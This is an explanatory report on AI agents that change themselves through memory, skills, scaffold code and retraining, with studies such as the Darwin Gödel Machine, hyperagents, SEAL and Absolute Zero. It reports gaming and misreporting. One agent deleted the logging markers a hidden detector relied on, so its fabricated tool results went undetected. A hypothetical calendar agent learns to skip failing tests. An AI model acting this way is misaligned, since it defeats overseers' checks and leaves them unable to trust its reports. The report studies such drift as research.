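# Forecasting self-directed learning and self-modification in AI agents

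## What does it mean for an AI agent to direct its own learning or change itself?

Some AI agents change as they work. They keep notes on past jobs, write small programs to reuse, edit the software that runs them and, in a few research systems, retrain their underlying model. Researchers call an agent self-evolving if its own experience updates stored state that shapes its later behaviour. Such an agent can behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday even if its developer released no new version in between, so a safety test from Monday covers a slightly different system. Forecasting such agents means estimating how capable they will become after many small changes, and whether they will still behave as their developers intended.

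### The parts that can change

The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This enables it to answer questions, write code and make plans. What the model learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for any input. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends. On its own, a model takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

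An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what it observes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when it runs only once. The code, prompts, tools and control logic around the model are its scaffold (many authors say "harness"). The scaffold assembles the model's input at each step, runs the commands the model outputs, and passes the results back to it. Most of the scaffold consists of readable files, so an agent that can edit files can often edit its own scaffold. Chen and colleagues consider this the most concrete sense in which an agent rewrites itself.

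*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) sorts changes by the part of the agent they affect: the model, memory, tools or workflow. The model's weights change when the agent retrains on new examples, often ones it generated itself. Memory holds records and lessons from earlier tasks, which the scaffold retrieves and adds to the model's input. Tools are programs the agent can call, and this category also includes skills, which are reusable instructions that sometimes come with scripts. The workflow is the order of steps in a job, including any division of labour among several models.

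Other papers divide the agent slightly differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), on which Shao and colleagues build, lists model, context, tools and architecture. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts skills and executable code separately from tools, while *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) still uses the four-part division. Which part changed matters more than what it is called, because a person can read a new line in a memory file and delete it but can't read a change to a few billion weights in the same way.

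### The update loop

Shao and colleagues write the agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow. Given a task, the agent produces a trajectory τ, the full record of the situations it met and the actions it took. Feedback r follows, either from outside (a test passes, a customer complains) or from the agent's own assessment of its work. An "evolution function" f then takes the present agent, the record and the feedback, and returns the next version of the agent:

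θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The new agent moves on to the next task, and the cycle repeats. An update is one such lasting change, whether it adds a single memory entry or retrains the whole model.

A coding agent is fixing a bug in a calendar program. It edits a function and runs the tests, and one fails. The agent learns from the error message that the test needs the computer's clock to be on London time, so it changes the setting and reruns the tests, which pass. The log of this work is τ, and the test results are r. The scaffold then sends the log back to the model with a standing instruction to write down anything worth remembering. The model returns one line, which says to set the clock to London time before testing this program, and the scaffold adds it to a file. That file is mem, so θ′ differs from θ by one sentence, and the weights are unchanged. On the next job in the same program, the line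 is part of the model's input, and the agent gets the setting right the first time.

The same failure could have led to a change in any other part of the agent. The agent might have written a script that sets the clock, which would be a new tool, or added a settings check to the start of every job, which would be a new workflow. Training on the log would have changed the weights. Real systems work much like the calendar agent. For example, SE-Agent, a coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, condenses its past trajectories into strategies and supplies them to the model when a new task begins.

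Zhou and colleagues break f into stages. The system proposes a changed version of itself, something assesses the proposal, and a rule decides whether to keep it. An update gate is a test that a proposed update must pass before the agent keeps it. The calendar agent had no update gate, so the line it wrote stayed.

That matters because, in Shao and colleagues' formulation, the designer looks for the f that yields the highest total utility over a series of tasks, and utility usually means task performance. Safety counts only if the feedback reflects it. Suppose the calendar agent had instead written the lesson "Skip the clock tests, since they fail for reasons unrelated to the code." The next job would also have ended with every remaining test passing, and sooner. Shao and colleagues coined the word misevolution for self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or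 harmful results. Drift is a gradual, unintended change in behaviour or goals over many updates.

When the calendar agent writes a lesson after each job, it is modifying itself, which means making a lasting change to its own memory, skills, scaffold or weights. But whoever built its scaffold decided that it should write those lessons, and the agent supplied only the wording. No example so far involves self-directed learning, in which the agent decides what to study or practise and how much effort to give it. Absolute-Zero, another system in the tests by Shao and colleagues, goes some way towards this because a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks it could learn from and solving them. An agent can also direct its own learning without modifying itself. For example, it might spend an hour reading a manual on its own initiative and lose everything it read when the task ends.

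### Doing better, keeping a change, and getting better at changing

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, complain that the terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. Much of the confusion comes from treating a good second draft as a lasting improvement. A model that drafts, criticises and revises an answer may well do better on that task, but this improves only its trajectory and leaves its parameters θ unchanged. Chen and colleagues write that refined outputs "evaporate" when the episode ends, whereas changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

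A change can last without making the agent better at improving itself. The line about London time helps with one calendar program but does not make the agent's next lesson any better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better". On this view, engineering a faster kind of computer memory would count, but buying more memory would not, because it makes the system faster without making it better at improving itself.

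In the notation above, an agent gets better at improving itself when f improves. This may happen even if the developers never revise f, because the agent's own model often carries out part of it. The model wrote the calendar lesson, for example, so an update that improves its reasoning may also improve the lessons it writes later. Some systems go further and can edit the mechanism that changes them. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own program. Zhou and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only when a system modifies itself, keeps the modification, and uses the changed system both for later tasks and for further modifications.

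Even when an agent's improvements help it improve itself further, the total gain may be small. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more passes it stops getting faster. Whether the gains shrink in the same way for today's agents is an empirical question.

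Chen and colleagues base their own main distinction on whether the test that defines "better" is fixed. In what they call bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a test it cannot alter. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, and no fixed outside standard remains. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

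### One agent, or a company building the next model

The changes described so far happen inside one agent, but a larger feedback loop forms when AI companies use their models to help build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Some of that work goes into building later versions of Claude. The improvement appears in a successor after a training run, not in the agent that wrote the code. People still choose most of the research problems and judge the results.

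Yampolskiy called this kind of arrangement indirect recursive improvement, as opposed to direct improvement, where the system makes all the modifications itself. The two loops also differ in whom they affect. A bad memory entry may impair one copy of an agent on one user's machine, while a flaw in a new model reaches everyone who uses it. The loops can overlap, since an agent that accumulates its own notes and skills may also be doing research on the next model.

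In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reasonably asks what "self" refers to in the larger loop. He worries about the feedback. Models have improved fastest at tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code, and he sees no reason to infer that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to drive their own progress, such as dropping a failed approach and starting again. Anthropic has replied to this kind of objection that research judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, and that even without it the speed-up would compound, because each researcher can direct far more work than before. The disagreement is about r, specifically whether a good enough signal exists for the parts of research that no test can mark right or wrong.

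### Where the idea came from, and what people now mean by it

Both loops are old ideas. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that may change any of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change will help. Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of a "seed AI", an AI built to understand and modify itself. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) distinguished weak from strong self-improvement.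 His example of the weak kind is human culture, in which knowledge accumulates and makes further knowledge easier to get while human brains stay the same. In the strong kind, the gains feed back into the intelligence that produces them. By that distinction, the self-improvement of an agent with fixed weights and a growing notebook looks mostly weak. Yudkowsky also expected human programmers to do nearly all the improving in the early stages.

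The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has since come to cover more than any one of these ideas, so people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of rival terms, most of them used only by the people who coined them. In a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sort current uses of the phrase by how strict they are. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Favaro and Clark say "We are not there yet", but they mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

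The stricter definitions do not lie on a single scale, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could take over all of AI research without setting off Good's explosion, if new ideas become harder to find or another input, such as computing power, runs short. The paper drops "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and focuses on "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. This report uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for that strong case and keeps "recursive self-improvement" in its modest sense, for improvement that also makes the system better at producing further improvements, however slightly.

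People have argued since I. J. Good about how fast an agent or a line of models will improve. How their behavior will change needs a separate forecast. The calendar agent that learned to skip tests would have finished its jobs sooner, which could look like improvement. An agent's habits could also keep changing after its skills stop improving.

Someone who watched only the pace of AI progress could miss the start of compounding self-improvement, or raise a false alarm. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the company-level loop with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, small gains compound from one development cycle to the next. It need not cross one at any particular level of capability, and it can do so before any acceleration is visible. Progress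 can also be fast while the number is below one, for instance because a company has bought more chips.

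## How do today's agents change themselves?

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways an agent can change itself into changes to its scaffold (notes, skills and code) and changes to its model's weights. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, while retraining the weights makes the gain available across many tasks.

For a forecast, the test that scores a proposed change matters most, because these systems improve at whatever it rewards.

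### Notes and skills

The calendar agent's line about London time shows how an agent writes a note, but the agent needs a second mechanism to find that note again. A scaffold with a dozen notes can paste them all into the model's input. After months of work there may be thousands, and the scaffold has to select which ones to include. It commonly compares the new job's description with each stored note and adds the few closest matches. A note has no effect if the search misses it, and it can mislead the model if the search retrieves it for the wrong job.

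Skills suit longer procedures. If the calendar agent had to set the clock, load sample data and restart a server before every test, it could store the routine as one skill. Many scaffolds show the model only a brief description of each skill and let it open the full text when a job seems to need it, which keeps the input short.

The simplest systems, such as the calendar agent, have no update gate to test new entries, so each entry stays until something deletes it. Some newer systems train a model to manage what is stored. CODESKILL does this for its collection of skills using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (August 2026), an overview, credits CODESKILL with a gain of 8.24 points on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work.

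Most of the other scores in that overview come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. People have checked that the issues are solvable. The agent receives the code and a description of the issue, and it succeeds if hidden tests pass after its edits. MemCoder, which refines memories of code commits, went from 68.4% to 77.8%. Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for itself while working on a task, went from 70.6% to 75.4%. SWE-Exp, which distils lessons from experience, reached 73.0%, but without a "before" score it is hard to tell how much the lessons helped, since most of that result may be due to the underlying model.

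By August 2026, memory and tools were adding roughly five to ten percentage points to the success rates of coding agents that already solved about 70% of these tasks. Ren and colleagues write that self-improving agents are now moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Memory is probably the easiest part to deploy, since an agent can add a line to a file without access to the model's weights.

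### Code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites the program that runs it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries each change and checks the results, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that the change would help.

It starts with one deliberately simple agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The DGM then repeats this loop:

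1. It picks a parent from an archive of past agents, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks to show that it can still edit code, then 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
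5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The choice of parent in step 1 is a weighted lottery. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four children, the weight is down to 0.1. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.05, so it is a long shot but still in the draw.

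The update gate checks only that a child can still modify itself, so a bad score never keeps it out of the archive. The score does affect how often the child becomes a parent. On SWE-bench, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent, and a gate that rejected such children would have cut that line off.

The DGM's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% after 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. As of April 2025, the best open-source agent checked by the benchmark's maintainers had been built by hand and scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the DGM's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with o3-mini attempting the tasks.

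The team also switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed. The Polyglot figures in this comparison come from a 50-task subset, so they differ from the full-benchmark scores.

| Version of the DGM (2025) | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
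| Always edits the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive matters a great deal, because without it one bad edit hampers every later one and the agent ends up roughly where it began. Self-improvement contributes less. An editor that never improved still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so the evidence that the agent became better at changing itself rests on the other 11.

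Those 11 points should be read with caution because the SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The run without self-improvement and the run without the archive each cost about $10,000, so the comparison matches the number of rounds but not the spending. Results on Polyglot were fairly steady, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs. There is also other evidence that the editor improved, since 51.3% of the child agents in the full method could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

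Most of the changes were improvements a good programmer would make to a clumsy tool. The agent replaced whole-file overwriting with an edit command that swaps one exact string for another. Later versions made several attempts at each task and used another model to pick the best.

These improvements carried over unevenly to other models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent gained barely a point when it moved from o3-mini to either of two Claude models (from 35.6% to 36.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Zhang and colleagues read both results as signs of generality. I think the Polyglot result more likely means that the agent's scaffold had mostly compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

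 A better model may simply have less need of it, and the paper itself allows that stronger models could make some scaffold engineering unnecessary.

A month earlier, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) had introduced SICA, which also edits its whole codebase and has no separate agent in charge of the edits. It evaluates itself on cost and speed as well as benchmark performance. SICA rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. SICA always builds on the best version so far, and the last row of the table uses a similar rule. The DGM's less strict, random selection scored about ten points higher than that row. The main scores reported for SICA and the DGM come from different subsets, so they can't show which selection method is better.

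Later work on scaffold code starts from stronger baselines. According to the August 2026 overview, HarnessFix, which repairs a scaffold by analyzing records of its failures, improves from 45.3% to 57.3% on SWE-bench Verified tasks. GEA, in which a group of agents share their experience, reaches 71.0%.

### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The DGM can get better at improving itself because its tasks are coding tasks, and rewriting its own program is also coding. An agent that practised writing poetry would not get better at editing its source code. The DGM also can't change step 2 of its loop, where o1 diagnoses a failure by following instructions that people wrote.

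*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The archive, the lottery and the benchmark test work much as they do in the DGM.

The scores below are from the November 2026 version of the paper and are medians over five runs. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. The more telling results come from outside coding:

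- In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. Accuracy on unseen papers went from 0 to 0.710, against 0.630 for an existing hand-built reviewer.
- In robotics, the agent writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking forward, and the final test asked for the greatest possible torso height. The score went from 0.060 to 0.372.

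The original DGM scored 0 on both. When the researchers rewrote its diagnosis instructions by hand for each domain, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and its difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant. Hyperagents appear to have adapted to each domain on their own, while the DGM needed people to adapt it.

The team tested whether the meta agent had learned anything general by giving it an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze the meta agent, and let it produce up to 50 new task agents for grading. They then measured how much the best of these outperformed the starting task agent.

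The untrained meta agent and agents from the hand-customised DGM both achieved a median gain of 0, while the experienced hyperagents gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent produced 0.100, so the skill of making improvements was almost all that carried over.

This is the most direct evidence so far of an agent that has become better at changing itself, but the starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain. The starting grader scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from noticing and fixing that. A fresh hyperagent reached 0.610 when given 200 rounds and freedom to edit its own meta agent. One that began with the inherited skills reached 0.640, but the difference was not significant. The inherited skills seem to have increased the speed of improvement more than the highest score the agent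 could reach.

Examples of the inherited skill appear in the logs, where hyperagents wrote a tracker to compare scores across generations and a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one run, the file contained a note that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that generation 66 had overcorrected and was accepting 94% of papers. The next entry set out stricter criteria for rejection. Without being told to keep such a file, the agent had in effect built the kind of memory system that other researchers design by hand.

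### Weights: writing the lessons and setting the problems

These systems all leave the model's weights unchanged, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes the material for its own retraining. The paper compares this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

Suppose the model has to absorb a short factual passage. It reads the passage and writes a list of implications, which the paper calls a self-edit. If M is the model and e the self-edit, ordinary training on the passage and the list gives an updated model:

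M′ = train(M, e)

M′ then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL adds an outer loop that teaches the model to write better self-edits, the notes it writes and trains on. For each passage, SEAL samples several self-edits, trains a copy of the model on each, and tests which copy answers best. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that produced the best copy.

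The team tested this in 2025 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

The increase from 39.7% to 47.0% is the most informative, because only the model's skill at writing notes for itself changed. The gain was smaller when the model studied 200 passages at once, from 41.0% before the outer loop to 43.8% after it.

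SEAL can also choose its own training settings. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, a still smaller model chose how to vary the examples and how fast to learn from them. After outer-loop training, its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew could be solved with the right settings.

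Two problems make SEAL hard to use continuously. As the model learned successive passages, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The outer loop also needs questions and an answer key for each passage.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use an answer key. The model sets itself problems, each made up of a short program, an input and the resulting output. It then sees part of a problem and has to supply the rest. It might predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

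As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to get the correct output. The system throws out programs that crash, call certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. The solver then tries each problem several times. The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the solver's success rate, except that the reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds. One success in eight tries gives the proposer 0.875, and seven in eight gives it 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, and training on both rewards updates the same weights.

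In the 2025 results, a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code. The model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

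"Zero" refers only to the practice problems, though. The starting model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that uses human-written problems. It also occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which the team called an "uh-oh moment".

Later work has mostly tried to give the model more control over the procedure or to move self-play onto realistic tasks. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (January 2026) redefines a self-edit as any executable procedure a system uses to try to improve itself, which in principle includes collecting data or rewriting the scaffold. In its experiments, as in SEAL's, the model still controls only the training data and settings, and the operation that updates the weights is fixed.

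Coding agents are short of good practice tasks. *Socratic-SWE* (June 2026) argues that existing methods make synthetic tasks without regard to the agent's own training experience, and proposes using skills derived from the agent's past work. The August 2026 overview also lists SSR, which trains a software agent through self-play and gains 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Who controls the test?

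For all their differences, these systems get their verdicts from somewhere the agent is not supposed to reach.

| System | What it changes | What scores the change |
|---|---|---|
| DGM (2025) | Scaffold code | Hidden tests in a coding benchmark |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Scaffold code, including the improvement procedure | Past conference decisions, a robot simulator, experts' grades |
| SEAL (2025) | Weights, through self-written training text | Questions with an answer key |
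| Absolute Zero (2025) | Weights, through self-made problems | A Python interpreter |

Absolute Zero comes closest to independence because it sets its own tasks, but it doesn't grade its own answers. Hyperagents can rewrite more of themselves than any of the others, but they can't change some parts of the system, including the evaluator, the task data and the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety and partly to stop the agent from gaming its score.

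A side experiment also let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, they repeatedly developed versions of a standard method for balancing proven options against untried ones. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule, but none of the differences was significant. Agents can evidently take over some of the process around the test, though here they did no better than their designers.

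Some systems don't use an outside test. A model can grade its own answers, or treat the answer it gives most often as correct. Zweiger and colleagues accept that such methods have improved results in mathematics, but argue that the model's present ability to judge limits how far they can go. A model that is confidently wrong will reward itself for wrong answers. As a compromise, they suggest replacing the answer key with exam questions that the model writes while it still has the passage in its context.

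Self-modifying programs already needed reliable evaluation in the 1980s. Ren and colleagues give the example of EURISKO, which could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and weeded out rules that led nowhere. Ren and colleagues see the same need in modern agents. The work in Chen and colleagues' survey is also mainly bounded self-refinement, in which an agent improves itself against a fixed test.

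A test kept outside the agent's control can still measure the wrong thing. The paper-review agents learned to predict conference decisions, which is not the same as judging papers well. A score based on only 60 tasks can also rise by chance without the agent improving, a problem that statistical update gates try to address.

An agent may also find a way to tamper with a test it was meant to leave alone. In a separate experiment, the DGM team asked the system to stop the model from falsely claiming to have used a tool and making up the result. The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool, and a detector flagged the model for faking if those markers appeared in the model's own text. The team hid the detector's code from the agent and told it not to change the markers. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers,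 which left the detector with nothing to find even though the model still made up results.

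## How much effort would an agent give to its own learning, and on what?

Developers decided how long the systems described so far would practise and what they would study. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds, and Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages that SEAL studied. An agent that directs its own learning has to make these choices itself. Each hour it spends studying is an hour it doesn't spend on its job, so studying is worthwhile only if enough work follows to make up for the lost time.

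Suppose an agent has T hours for a job, and each hour of study adds 2% of its starting speed. If it studies for x hours and works for the rest, its output, counted in hours of work at the starting speed, is

output = (T − x)(1 + 0.02x)

With T = 100, the first hour of study gives up one unit of output but makes the other 99 hours 2% faster, which adds almost two units. Each further hour of study helps less, because fewer hours remain to speed up and the agent gives up more productive work. After 25 hours of study, the agent works at 1.5 times its starting speed and has 75 hours left. One more hour would give up about 1.5 units of output and add about 2% of 75, which is also 1.5, so the agent should stop there. Its output is 75 × 1.5 = 112.5, compared with 100 if it never studies.

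The best study time works out as T/2 − 25 hours, or zero if that number is negative.

| Hours available | Best study time | Output | Output with no study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 75 | 312.5 | 200 |

Agents that run for longer gain more from studying, and the gain grows faster than the running time. If companies give agents longer jobs, study becomes more worthwhile even if the agents get no better at learning. Sharing notes also makes study more worthwhile. A lone agent with 50 hours should not study at all, but if nine others with 50 hours each can use its notes, its first hour of study takes one hour away from its work and adds about ten hours of work across the group.

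The example assumes that the agent forgets nothing. If it forgets half of what it learns, the gain drops to 1% an hour, and the best study time for the 100-hour job falls from 25 hours to none. Real skills also level off, but the agent in the example would be 21 times as fast after 1,000 hours of study. The example also ignores the cost of computing. A run as expensive as the DGM's makes sense only if the improved agent then does a great deal of work.

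The agent also can't know the gain in advance. Suppose each hour of study is equally likely to add 4% or nothing, depending on whether study works for this agent. The average is still 2%, so an agent that had to commit to a plan would still study for 25 hours and expect an output of 112.5. But if the first hour reveals whether study works, the agent can stop there if it doesn't, for an output of 99, or continue to 37.5 hours if it does, for an output of 156. The average is then about 128, and more than half of the gain over not studying comes from finding out early whether study works.

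### Choosing what to study

That trial hour is a small example of a trade-off in all learning between exploring (trying options of unknown value) and exploiting (sticking with what has worked best so far). The DGM's lottery for parents balances the two using a benchmark score, but an agent preparing for jobs it hasn't seen yet needs some other signal.

One candidate is the agent's own mistakes. It could study whatever it predicts worst, on the theory that this is where it has most to learn. Imagine that the calendar agent keeps these records:

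| Topic | Error rate last week | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|
| Adding dates | 2% | 2% |
| Converting time zones | 40% | 25% |
| Guessing coin tosses | 50% | 50% |

An agent that seeks out prediction errors would guess coin tosses forever, because it could never learn to predict them. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that such a robot might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that never stops watching a screen of static.

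In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) instead rewards the agent for improvement. When the agent finds a pattern in its past observations, it can store them in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved. He describes this as the steepness of the learning curve. The agent gets no reward from a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn, or from white noise, which has no pattern to learn. In the table, the agent would choose time zones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) applies the same approach to current exploration methods by rewarding improvements in the agent's predictive model.

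In practice, researchers often measure learning progress on a task g as the change in performance p over a recent period:

LP(g) = |p(g, now) − p(g, earlier)|

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) notes that this measure favours tasks where performance has changed most in either direction. A skill that is getting worse therefore gets more practice, which offsets some of the forgetting that the 100-hour example ignored. Absolute Zero rewards difficulty instead, so a puzzle that the model solves only occasionally, by luck, would keep earning a high reward. Its filter for inconsistent programs removes only the most obvious cases.

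Measured progress can also be misleading. If the calendar agent switches from time zones to dates, its overall error rate falls from 25% to 2%, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues found that, for this reason, a simple progress reward leads a robot to keep switching between activities. Their method compares each attempt with earlier attempts in similar situations. A physical robot using this method on a baby's play mat began with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things and avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

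The progress signal is also weakest where learning is slow. *PAC* (2026) uses progress to help choose practice tasks for language models. Without the progress signal, the model spent too little time on mathematics because it kept practicing a task it had nearly mastered. With the progress signal but no second signal for how learnable each task was, the model lost accuracy on harder mathematics and coding tests, where gains came slowly and the progress estimate was noisy. An agent guided only by progress could give up on a difficult skill just before it started to improve.

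Choosing tasks by learning progress could also miss what a skill leads to. Learning to read a program's error logs may bring little visible progress at first but make every later bug easier to fix. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model a description of the tasks and the learner, and uses its judgements to estimate what training on each task would lead to. On some individual target tasks, this produced substantial progress where choosing by learning progress achieved little or none. Today's agents already contain a language model, so they might plan their study this way.

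No measure of progress distinguishes a useful skill from a harmful one. A coding agent, for example, might make its fastest progress at passing its own tests without writing correct code. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### Studying while nobody is waiting

Agents spend much of their time waiting for requests. Studying during that time doesn't reduce their work, so output in the example becomes T(1 + 0.02x). Only the cost of computing and the usefulness of the material limit how much study makes sense.

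*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of this. A model normally receives a question together with background, such as documents or a codebase, and does all its reasoning while the user waits. In this method, the model receives the background in advance, infers what it can, and rewrites the background. When the question arrives, the model answers from the rewritten version with much less further reasoning.

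The researchers split existing mathematics problems into background and question. Working through the background beforehand cut the reasoning needed at answer time by about five times for the same accuracy, and extra preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on another. With ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing costs ten times as much while a user waits. Preparation was less worthwhile with few questions per background, which fits the finding from the longer job that study is more useful when there is more work to apply it to.

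The gains were larger when the background made the question easy to predict. When the models could reason at length after seeing the question, ordinary reasoning sometimes did slightly better, possibly because the prepared notes contained distractions. A test on coding tasks showed the same pattern, though the saving at low budgets was smaller, at about 1.5 times. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less preparation for such problems.

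Later systems also try to decide which preparation is worth doing. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, built ProAct, which predicts what a user will need next and gives each prediction a score:

S = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × knowledge gap + w₃ × added value + w₄ × timeliness

The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to one. ProAct researches a prediction only if S passes a threshold, and then decides whether to interrupt the user, save the result for a later reply or just store it. Compared with an assistant that only responds, it finished conversations in 14.8% fewer turns and had a 28.1% lower rate of unsupported claims. The researchers wrote the 200 test scenarios to contain predictable chains of needs, which suits the method, and real users may be harder to anticipate.

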